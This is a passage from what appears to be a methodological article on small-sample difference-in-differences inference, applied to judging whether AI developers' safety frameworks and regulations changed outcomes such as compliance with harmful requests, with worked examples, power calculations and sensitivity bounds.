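| Developer | Status | Change in score | Estimated effect without this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adopter | +12 | 5.5 |
| B | Adopter | +9 | 7 |
| C | Adopter | +6 | 8.5 |
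| D | Non-adopter | +5 | 7.75 |
| E | Non-adopter | +3 | 7.25 |
| F | Non-adopter | +2 | 7 |
| G | Non-adopter | +1 | 6.75 |
| H | Non-adopter | −1 | 6.25 |

The adopters gained 9 points on average and the non-adopters gained 2, so the DiD estimate is 7 points. Every test below assumes parallel trends.

The p-value for the hypothesis of no effect depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Standard error | p-value | What it requires of the errors |
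|---|---|---|---|
| Default clustered error, normal cutoff | 1.67 | 0.00003 | Many adopters and many non-adopters |
| Default clustered error, 7 degrees of freedom | 1.67 | 0.004 | Much the same |
| t-test with one shared variance | 1.84 | 0.009 | Normal, equally variable at all eight |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, null imposed | 1.67 | 0.016 | Similar at all eight |
| Jackknife, 7 degrees of freedom | 2.24 | 0.017 | Enough adopters |
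| Permutation test | None | 0.018 | Same distribution at all eight |
| Jackknife, Hansen's cutoff | 2.40 | 0.026 | Roughly normal, with similar variances |
| t-test with unequal variances | 2.00 | 0.073 | Normal, any variances |
| Sign-change test | None | 0.25 | Symmetric, any variances |

### From 0.00003 to 0.026

The adopters' changes differ from their own average by 3, 0 and −3 points, and the squares of these gaps add up to 18. The non-adopters' gaps are 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, with squares adding up to 20. The default formula divides each sum by the square of the group's size:

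$$\sqrt{\frac{18}{3^2} + \frac{20}{5^2}} = \sqrt{2 + 0.8} = 1.67.$$

The t-statistic is 7/1.67 = 4.18. The normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.00003, and the t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom gives 0.004, which is more than a hundred times larger. With only eight clusters, using the normal makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Karim and colleagues point out that almost all applied work with clustered regressions uses the t-distribution, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses the normal by default.

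The standard error itself is also too small on average. Dividing by 3 × 2 and 5 × 4 instead of 3² and 5² removes the bias, and gives a variance of 3 + 1 = 4 and a standard error of 2. The jackknife overshoots this figure. The squared differences between its eight leave-one-out estimates and 7 add up to 5.75, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8} \times 5.75} = 2.24.$$

The t-statistic falls to 3.12 and the p-value rises to 0.017. Developers A and C account for 4.5 of the 5.75, so most of the standard error comes from the three adopters. Seven degrees of freedom therefore overstate how much information the standard error contains. Hansen's adjustment gives 4 degrees of freedom for this design and a p-value of 0.026.

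In the wild cluster bootstrap with the null imposed, 4 of the 256 sign patterns produce a t-statistic at least as far from zero as 4.18, so the p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. Without the null imposed, the adopters' residuals are only 3, 0 and −3, and the largest bootstrap t-statistic is 3.7, which is below 4.18, so the p-value is an implausible zero.

### Equal or unequal variances

If the errors are normal and have the same variance at all eight developers, an analyst can estimate that variance from all of them, (18 + 20)/6 = 6.33, and the ordinary two-sample t-test is exact. The test gives a standard error of 1.84 and, with 6 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.009. Alvarez and colleagues credit Donald and Lang with working out this approach for DiD.

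Ibragimov and Müller, in *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, drop the assumption of equal variances. The estimated variances are 9 for the adopters and 5 for the non-adopters, which gives a standard error of 2 and a t-statistic of 3.5. With 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of adopters, the p-value is 0.073 and the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 15.6 points.

Almost all of the increase in the p-value from 0.009 to 0.073 comes from the drop in degrees of freedom from 6 to 2, since a t-statistic of 3.5 with 6 degrees of freedom would have given 0.013. Two degrees of freedom is right for the worst case, in which the adopters' outcomes vary so much that nearly all the uncertainty comes from them and has to be estimated from only three numbers.

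These data can't show whether the two groups have equal variances. The adopters' variance is 1.8 times the non-adopters', but with groups this small, a standard test would reject equality only if the ratio exceeded about 10.6. An analyst who assumes equal variances has to justify that from knowledge of the companies.

### Reassigning adopters and flipping signs

There are 56 ways to choose three adopters from eight developers. The actual choice gives the largest estimate, because A, B and C have the three largest changes. The most extreme estimate in the other direction is −6.3, which comes from treating F, G and H as the adopters. The p-value is therefore 1/56, or 0.018. The 95% interval, found by testing every possible effect, runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points.

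The permutation test's p-value of 0.018 is the lowest it can return, and it would be the same if the adopters had gained 40, 30 and 20 points. This is why the test looks weaker here than the t-test with a shared variance, although both treat the eight developers as interchangeable. The t-test assumes normality, so its p-value also depends on how far ahead the adopters are.

Permuting t-statistics, the alternative that MacKinnon and Webb studied, gives the same p-value here, but by a small margin. With variances estimated separately in each group, the actual t-statistic is 3.500, and the t-statistic computed as if F, G and H had adopted is −3.498. A slightly different score at one company could have doubled the p-value to 2/56.

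For the sign-change test, the adopters' separate effects are 10, 7 and 4 points, each measured against the non-adopters' average. All three are positive, which is the most extreme result possible with three adopters, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. This is slightly too low because all three effects are measured against the same non-adopters. With normal errors of equal variance, they would have the same sign by chance about 33% of the time instead of 25%.

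An analyst who reports the largest p-value, as Alvarez and colleagues suggest, should leave out the sign-change test, because its p-value cannot fall below 0.25 with three adopters. From the remaining tests, an analyst who doubts that the adopters are as steady as the other developers would report 0.073, and one who is willing to assume it would report roughly 0.01 to 0.03.

### If only developer A had adopted

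If we remove B and C from the data, the estimate rises to 12 − 2 = 10 points. With no variation among the adopters, the default formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ and a t-statistic of 11.2, so the evidence appears far stronger even though the data include two fewer companies.

The permutation test gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17, because A has the largest change of the six. A t-test gives 0.015, but it assumes that errors are normal and that A's variance equals the non-adopters'. Under Lau and Li's formula, the result stops being significant at the 5% level once A's standard deviation is about 1.5 times the non-adopters'.

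### If the three adopted in turn

Suppose instead that A adopts in period 2 of a four-period study, B in period 3 and C in period 4. The three dates can now be assigned to the eight developers in 336 ways. The eight changes in the table are not enough to calculate a permutation p-value, because reassigning the dates changes which periods count as "before" and "after" for a developer. The analyst would need every developer's score in every period.

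Athey and Imbens conclude in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) that the usual clustered standard errors are too large if adoption dates are random. In one simulated design, the 95% intervals contained the true value 99.9% of the time. But those simulations had 30 units, so they don't show that the intervals are reliable for a cohort of one company.

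When each date has only one adopter, the jackknife again treats real differences in effect as noise. Suppose the requirement raises every adopter's score by 4 points in its first period, 10 in its second and 16 in its third, and the data contain no noise. The average effects are 10 points for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, the same as in the example, and the average of the six group-time effects is 8 points.

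Leaving out A lowers that average to 6, and leaving out B or C raises it to 8.5 or 8.8. The jackknife standard error is therefore about 2.1 points, even though the estimate has no error. According to Karim and colleagues, Weiss excluded the jackknife from a comparison of DiD methods because it does not suit every staggered design.

### The smallest effect eight developers could reveal

The earlier power calculation treated $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the developers' changes, as known, but an analyst has to estimate it. Schochet (2021), in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, multiplies the standard error by the sum of two values from the t-distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power. With a single adoption date and equal variances, the smallest effect that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is

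$$\left(t_{0.975} + t_{0.80}\right)\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_0}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ are again the numbers of adopters and non-adopters. The degrees of freedom are the number of developers minus two, the same count that *Correct power for cluster-randomized difference-in-difference trials with loss to follow-up* (2019) uses for trials. For three adopters and five non-adopters this gives

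$$(2.45 + 0.91) \times 0.73\,\sigma \approx 2.45\,\sigma.$$

| Adopters | Non-adopters | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.07σ |
| 3 | 5 | 2.45σ |
| 3 | 6 | 2.31σ |
| 4 | 5 | 2.19σ |
| 3 | 10 | 2.03σ |
| 10 | 5 | 1.66σ |
| 3 | Unlimited | 1.62σ |
| 12 | 10 | 1.26σ |

Adding a fourth adopter lowers the detectable effect about twice as much as adding a sixth non-adopter, because the smaller group contributes more of the uncertainty. With three adopters, the detectable effect cannot fall below 1.62σ, however many non-adopters there are. With the safety index's five graded adopters and four non-adopters, the detectable effect is 2.19σ, the same as with four adopters and five non-adopters. It would be 1.9σ if σ were known.

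In the invented data, the shared estimate of σ is 2.5 points, so the detectable effect is about 6.2 points, and the estimated effect of 7 points only just exceeds it. But an estimate of σ from eight companies is imprecise. The 95% interval for σ runs from 1.6 to 5.5 points, so the detectable effect could be between 4 and 14 points.

Real scores may change much more than the ones in this example. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third round of the disclosure scores, gave IBM 95 out of 100, while the average was about 41. These figures are levels rather than changes. If the changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, a study of eight developers could reliably detect only effects of about 25 points or more, which is over half the average score.

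Allowing for unequal variances raises the required effect further. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the effective degrees of freedom can be far below the number of clusters minus one when cluster sizes are very uneven. In the eight-developer example, an analyst who allows for any variances, and so uses 2 degrees of freedom, would need an effect of roughly 4σ.

Measuring each developer more often reduces σ, but by less when shocks persist. If a developer's shocks are independent from period to period, using four periods on each side of adoption instead of one cuts the standard deviation of its change in half. Schochet's formula also allows for persistent shocks, and in test scores from 28 US school districts the correlation from one year to the next was nearly 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the three extra periods on each side reduce the standard deviation by only about 10%.

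Schochet's main finding is that staggered adoption requires larger samples. In the four-period study with independent shocks, where A, B and C adopt in turn, the smallest detectable effect is about 11% larger than if all three had adopted in the middle. This calculation compares each adopter with all five non-adopters. Dividing the non-adopters among the adopters, as Schochet's formula does, makes the smallest detectable effect 20% larger.

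Simulation is safer than any of these formulas when errors are skewed or correlated. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with 12 clusters, uses simulation because closed-form calculations would substantially overstate its power. It adds an effect of known size to artificial data, resamples both cluster-level shocks and within-cluster variation, and records how often the test detects the effect. For one set of outcomes, the test did not reach 80% power even with an effect of ten standard errors.

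## Design choices that leave a usable comparison

The corrections so far change only the uncertainty around the DiD estimate. If the estimate is biased, the bias will look like an effect even in a valid test. Chiu and colleagues rank departures from parallel trends, along with low power, as a bigger threat than the weighting problems of two-way fixed effects.

Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives an identity that shows the direction of two common biases. With a single adoption date and no sampling error,

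$$\text{true effect} = \theta + \varphi - \delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the DiD estimate. The anticipation effect $\varphi$ is how much the coming requirement had already changed the adopters' outcome in the last period before adoption. The trend gap $\delta$ is how much more the adopters' outcome would have changed than the non-adopters' if there had been no requirement. In the examples below, the outcome is the rate of compliance with harmful requests, so a negative effect is an improvement.

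### Developers choose when to adopt

Parallel trends can hold even if the more careful developers adopt first, provided that their lead would stay the same without the requirement (*Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, 2022). A developer's reasons for adopting at a particular moment are more of a problem. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) considers units that adopt when they expect the gains to exceed the costs. An AI developer might reach that point when it is about to release a much more capable model, which will itself change the outcome. If the new model can carry out harmful requests that its predecessor could not, $\delta$ is positive and the estimate understates the requirement's benefit. If it comes with better refusal training that the company had planned anyway, $\delta$ is negative and the estimate overstates the benefit.

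Developers may also adopt after a bad spell. Fenaroli models this with a job training programme that enrols workers whose earnings have just dipped and would have partly recovered anyway. Suppose a developer's compliance rate is temporarily 6 points above its usual level, and half the excess disappears each quarter. The rate falls by 3 points in the next quarter and 1.5 in the one after. If the requirement starts in the second of those quarters, DiD shows a spurious effect of −1.5 points, but the earlier 3-point fall gives some warning. If it starts in the first, the spurious effect is −3 points, with no earlier fall to give warning.

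### Acting before the date

Suppose a requirement lowers an adopter's rate by 8 points, but the company makes 3 points of that reduction before the formal date. The DiD estimate is −5, and adding $\varphi = -3$ recovers the true −8. Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect. If the company rushes out a risky model before the duty applies and its rate rises by 3 points, the estimate is −11.

If an adopter was already improving before adoption, an analyst can't tell from the data whether it was anticipating the requirements or following a trend that would have continued anyway. The two explanations require opposite corrections to the estimate. For example, when the estimate is −5 and the adopter had already improved by 2 points relative to the non-adopters, the true effect is −7 if that improvement was anticipation and −3 if it was a trend that continued at the same rate.

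Fenaroli uses the time between announcement and start to work out a plausible range for $\varphi$. The alternative, dating adoption from the announcement, would remove most of the staggering among framework publishers. One application is Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug benefit for older people, which began two years after its announcement. Some people may have put off buying drugs until the coverage started. Allowing for this made the finding of increased drug spending less robust, but it still held under a trend gap as large as the largest one before the reform.

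The nine months between the Seoul summit and the February 2025 deadline could serve the same purpose, but only with comparable test results from before the summit and the months after it.

### Rivals that respond

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) shows that if one company's adoption affects the others, DiD estimates the effect on adopters minus the effect on non-adopters and can't separate the two.

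Suppose a requirement lowers the adopters' rate by 8 points. If rivals copy part of what the adopters do and their rate falls by 3 points, the estimate is −5. If rivals relax their safeguards to win customers the adopters turn away, and their rate rises by 2 points, the estimate is −10. An estimate of zero could mean that the requirement did nothing or that it lowered every company's rate equally, and the difference would matter to a regulator.

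An analyst who can argue that rivals changed in the same direction as the adopters, but by less, can treat the estimate as a lower bound on the size of the effect. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes a similar bias towards zero in experiments where the treatment also affects the control group.

Adopters can affect one another too, as *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) points out. The estimate is then the effect of the whole group adopting, which may differ from the effect of one developer adopting alone. For example, a developer may find it easier to delay a release when its competitors are bound by the same safety requirement.

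Studies of local policies often deal with spillovers by choosing comparison areas far from the adopters. AI developers have no equivalent of distance. The companies least affected by Anthropic's policy are probably those that don't compete with it, and they are also the least similar to it.

### Shocks that hit the whole industry

An industry-wide shock drops out of a DiD estimate only if it affects adopters and non-adopters equally. Suppose someone publishes a new method of getting around safeguards, and it raises the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 6 points at the adopters but 2 points at the non-adopters. The shock adds 4 points to the estimate, enough to cancel out a true effect of −4. If it raised the rate more at the non-adopters, the requirement would look more effective than it is.

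Staggered adoption offers some protection against confounding by a single shock, because one shock is unlikely to coincide with every adoption date. That protection is weaker when seven of twelve developers adopt in the same month, and absent when a law binds all of them on the same day.

### Bounding the departure from parallel trends

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the assumption that $\delta$ is zero with a limit on its size. One version compares $\delta$ with the departures from parallel trends before adoption:

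$$|\delta| \le \bar M \times \text{largest earlier departure between neighbouring periods}.$$

The analyst chooses $\bar M$. A value of 1 means that the trend gap after adoption is no larger than the largest one before. Another version, for slow drifts, assumes that the earlier trend continues but lets its slope change by a limited amount each period. An analyst who knows the likely direction of the bias can also restrict its sign.

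The table applies these limits to an estimate of −5, where the adopters had already improved by 2 points relative to the non-adopters in the period before adoption. The last row uses Fenaroli's formula, which allows for anticipation and a trend gap together.

| Assumption | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Parallel trends after adoption | −5 |
| Trend gap no larger than the earlier one | −7 to −3 |
| Trend gap up to twice as large | −9 to −1 |
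| Trend gap no larger than the earlier one, and in the adopters' favour | −5 to −3 |
| Earlier trend continues, give or take 1 point | −4 to −2 |
| Between 1 and 2 points of the earlier change were anticipation, and the trend gap is no larger than the rest | −7 to −5 |

The last range is half as wide as the one in the second row, even though it relaxes two assumptions. It is narrower because part of the earlier change is known to have been anticipation, so less of that change is left to attribute to a difference in trends.

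These ranges widen over time. If the gap can grow by 2 points in every period, the effect three periods after adoption is uncertain by 6 points either way.

Roth and colleagues recommend reporting the *breakdown value*, which is the $\bar M$ at which the conclusion fails. In this example it is 2.5, so the trend gap would have to be two and a half times the earlier one to explain away the whole effect. A gap that large is easy to believe if, for example, the adopters replaced their main models at the same time as they adopted the requirements.

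The table ignores sampling error. Rambachan and Roth also provide confidence intervals, but these require approximately normal estimates and a reliable estimate of their variance, which data from only a few adopters can't provide. Their limits also require at least two periods before adoption, so they can't be applied to the safety index for the February 2025 adopters.

A cruder method avoids both problems. The analyst states the largest believable bias in points, then widens a small-sample confidence interval by that amount on each side. In the worked example with eight developers, the permutation interval ran from 1.7 to 12.3 points, so the finding of a positive effect holds for any bias smaller than about 1.7 points, a small margin for scores out of 100.

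### More developers and a longer record

With few non-adopters, the easiest way to add information is to include smaller companies and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This also lowers the smallest p-value that a permutation test can return. But smaller companies may follow different trends and have more erratic results. Some also aren't independent, because a company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model inherits much of that model's behaviour, so five companies building on the same model are closer to one cluster than to five.

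An analyst who doubts that either small or large non-adopters are a good match can use both. Roth and colleagues describe a method that bounds the effect using two comparison groups. Suppose a new attack method affects open-weight models more than the adopters' models, and affects small closed models less. If the adopters' rate changes by −8 points and the comparison groups' rates change by −5 and −1, the effect lies between −7 and −3. This only requires that, without the requirements, the adopters' trend would have fallen somewhere between the other two.

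Researchers can collect more data from before developers adopted the requirements by running today's tests on archived models. Open-weight models work well for this because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Using the same prompts and scoring for models from several years could avoid the changes in method that make the published indices hard to compare over time.

Testing models after their release has several pitfalls. Companies withdraw old closed models, and since most adopters release closed models while many non-adopters release open ones, the record would be less complete for the adopters. A test of the bare model also leaves out any filters that surrounded it when customers used it. Recent models may have seen well-known test prompts in training, so the prompts should be new. An old model may seem safe only because it was too weak to give a harmful answer. A test can show how a model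 behaves, but not whether the company tested it before release.

Documents can disappear as well. Zhu reports that the changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety policy, lists four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. The three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. Researchers who expect to evaluate a future requirement should save models, test results and documents now.

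### Choosing the outcome and fixing the plan

Halving $\sigma$, the spread of developers' unrelated changes, improves precision as much as quadrupling the numbers of both adopters and non-adopters, so choosing a steadier outcome may improve precision more than adding another company. For example, a company's average score across all the models it released in a year should vary less than the score of its latest model.

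As well as being steady, the outcome needs to be one that the requirement could plausibly change. If every developer already refuses 99% of a set of requests, $\sigma$ will be tiny, but the requirement can raise the refusal rate by at most one percentage point.

The analyst should choose this outcome, the adoption dates, the comparison group and the test before seeing the results. An analyst who runs a 5% test on each of ten independent outcomes, with no true effects, will get at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Having two possible dates for xAI and several defensible tests to choose from adds more chances of a false positive. Baker and colleagues recommend deciding which effect to estimate before choosing an estimator. Publishing these choices in advance is most convincing for requirements that haven't started, such as the state laws due on 1 January 2027.

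Zhu's study of framework revisions comes close to this standard. Zhu defined what counted as a change in a written codebook, but settled the final version after a first pass through the data had raised six questions. In one test, Zhu checked whether developers left fewer changes unidentified when they itemised them than when they described a revision in prose. They left 61% unidentified with itemised lists and 70% with prose.

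A permutation test over the 56 ways of labelling eight revisions gave a p-value of 0.13. Zhu rightly preferred this to treating all 392 changes as independent, which gave 0.10. Even the permutation p-value may be too low, because the eight revisions come from only six developers. Zhu also left out each developer in turn and recalculated the share of changes that weakened a commitment. It stayed between 67% and 78%, compared with 75% overall, so that finding doesn't depend on any single company.

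### Comparisons within a developer

An analyst can also compare risk areas within the same company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. A minority also address risks such as large-scale discrimination and child sexual exploitation. The analyst could therefore take the change in a developer's models in the areas its framework covers and subtract the change in the areas it omits. Subtracting the same difference at non-adopters gives a *triple difference*.

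Comparing two areas within the same company removes company-wide shocks, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose each area's change combines a company-wide shock with standard deviation $\sigma_C$ and an independent area-specific shock with standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The variance of the change in one area is $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2$, and the variance of the difference between two areas is $2\sigma_A^2$. The comparison reduces noise only if $\sigma_C$ is larger than $\sigma_A$.

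Comparing covered and omitted areas within a developer also doesn't increase the number of adopters. A company with ten covered areas and ten omitted ones made one decision to adopt, and the covered areas may share shocks that the omitted ones don't, such as a new biosecurity team. Each developer therefore contributes one number, the difference between its covered and omitted areas, and the analyst has to apply the same small-sample tests to those numbers.

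Spillovers are likely because the same model answers questions in every area. If training a model to refuse help with biological weapons makes it more cautious in general, the omitted areas improve too and the estimate is too small. If staff move from omitted areas to covered ones, the estimate is too large. *Three's a crowd* (2026) proposes a way to separate the effect from such spillovers. The method requires that spillovers operate in only one direction of the comparison and leave some comparable units unaffected, which is hard to establish within a single AI model.

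An analyst might also compare a company's models just above California's legal compute threshold with those just below it. But a developer could stop training slightly short of the threshold, or get the extra capability by running a smaller model for longer on each question. The models just below the threshold would then include those whose developers most wanted to avoid the rule. To check for this by looking for an unusual number of models just under the threshold, an analyst would need more frontier models than exist.

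Some rules vary by users' location. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. This kind of study can include thousands of users, but the ban applied to a whole country, so there was one adopter and at most two comparison countries. The comparison also measures what users lost without the tool, not whether regulation made the company safer.

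### Drawing lots for start dates

A regulator planning audits could solve several of these problems by randomizing the order in which developers start. Developers then couldn't choose their own dates, and the analyst would know the probability of each possible order. A permutation test of the sharp null hypothesis would therefore be exact, even if some developers' outcomes were more volatile than others'.

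The number of waves matters a great deal:

| Lottery | Possible assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 developers, two waves of three | 20 | 10% |
| 6 developers, three waves of two | 90 | 1.1% |
| 8 developers, two waves of four | 70 | 2.9% |
| 8 developers in four matched pairs, one of each pair first | 16 | 12.5% |
| 8 developers, four waves of two | 2,520 | 0.04% |

Matching similar developers in pairs usually makes an experiment more precise, but four pairs allow too few possible assignments for a result to be significant at the 5% level. If six developers start audits in waves, three waves are much better than two because they allow more possible assignments. The waves should be far enough apart for the audits to have an effect before the next group starts, since no unaudited developers are left for comparison once the last wave begins.

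A lottery doesn't make the outcome less variable, so the effect may still have to be large to be detectable. Companies in later waves may also prepare early or copy what they see at the first ones audited, which will usually make any effect look smaller than it is. The test still keeps its correct rejection rate if the audits do nothing, because there is then nothing to anticipate or copy. A regulator could reduce early preparation by announcing each wave only shortly before it starts.

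Delaying some audits also leaves some developers unaudited for longer. The delay is easier to defend when there are too few qualified auditors to start every audit at once.

### What to report

A study with so few developers can print its entire data set in one table, and it should. Readers also need to know how much the result depends on each company, what the chosen tests could have found and how much bias the conclusion can withstand. For the worked example, the summary would look like this:

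| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 7 points |
| Estimates leaving out one developer at a time | 5.5 to 8.5 points |
| Smallest possible p-value of the permutation test | 1.8% |
| Effect detectable with 80% power | About 6.2 points, but possibly between 4 and 14 |
| Largest p-value among the defensible tests | 7.3% |
| Bias that would overturn the permutation result | About 1.7 points |

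The full report should list each leave-one-out estimate beside the name of the omitted company, since readers may know something about that company that the analyst doesn't.

Reporting the largest p-value can reduce power, as Alvarez and colleagues warn, so analysts should leave out any test that could not have reached significance with the available number of developers. They should choose the tests in advance, because otherwise they can too easily find a reason to drop whichever one gave an inconvenient answer.

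### Bayesian models and case studies

Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the possible effects instead of testing whether the estimate is significant. The analyst states how likely different effects seemed beforehand (the *prior*) and updates those probabilities with the data. Suppose the estimate is −5 points with a known standard error of 3. If the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the updated estimate is −2.5, with an 88% probability that the requirement helped. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, the updated estimate is −4.6 and the probability is about 95%.

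With many developers, the two analysts would reach similar conclusions, but with few, their conclusions depend heavily on their priors. The method also doesn't solve the problem of the missing standard error, because the analyst needs a prior for how volatile the adopters are. It does require the analyst to state these judgements openly. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, extend the idea to trend gaps. The analyst specifies how likely gaps of different sizes are, rather than setting a hard limit, and then updates these probabilities using the trends before adoption.

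With only one adopter, a case study may be more informative than any of these tests. The researcher can trace whether the requirement changed a particular decision, such as whether to delay a release after a dangerous test result. This requires dated records and people willing to talk, and companies control access to both. One year after the 2023 White House commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that six replied. The magazine found evidence of technical measures such as watermarking, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting. It could not show which of these steps the companies would have taken anyway.

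Close reading of documents can establish some facts without statistics or a comparison group. Zhu found that Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once gave the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The later version omits that figure and refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Finding out whether the change affected the models would require a comparison.
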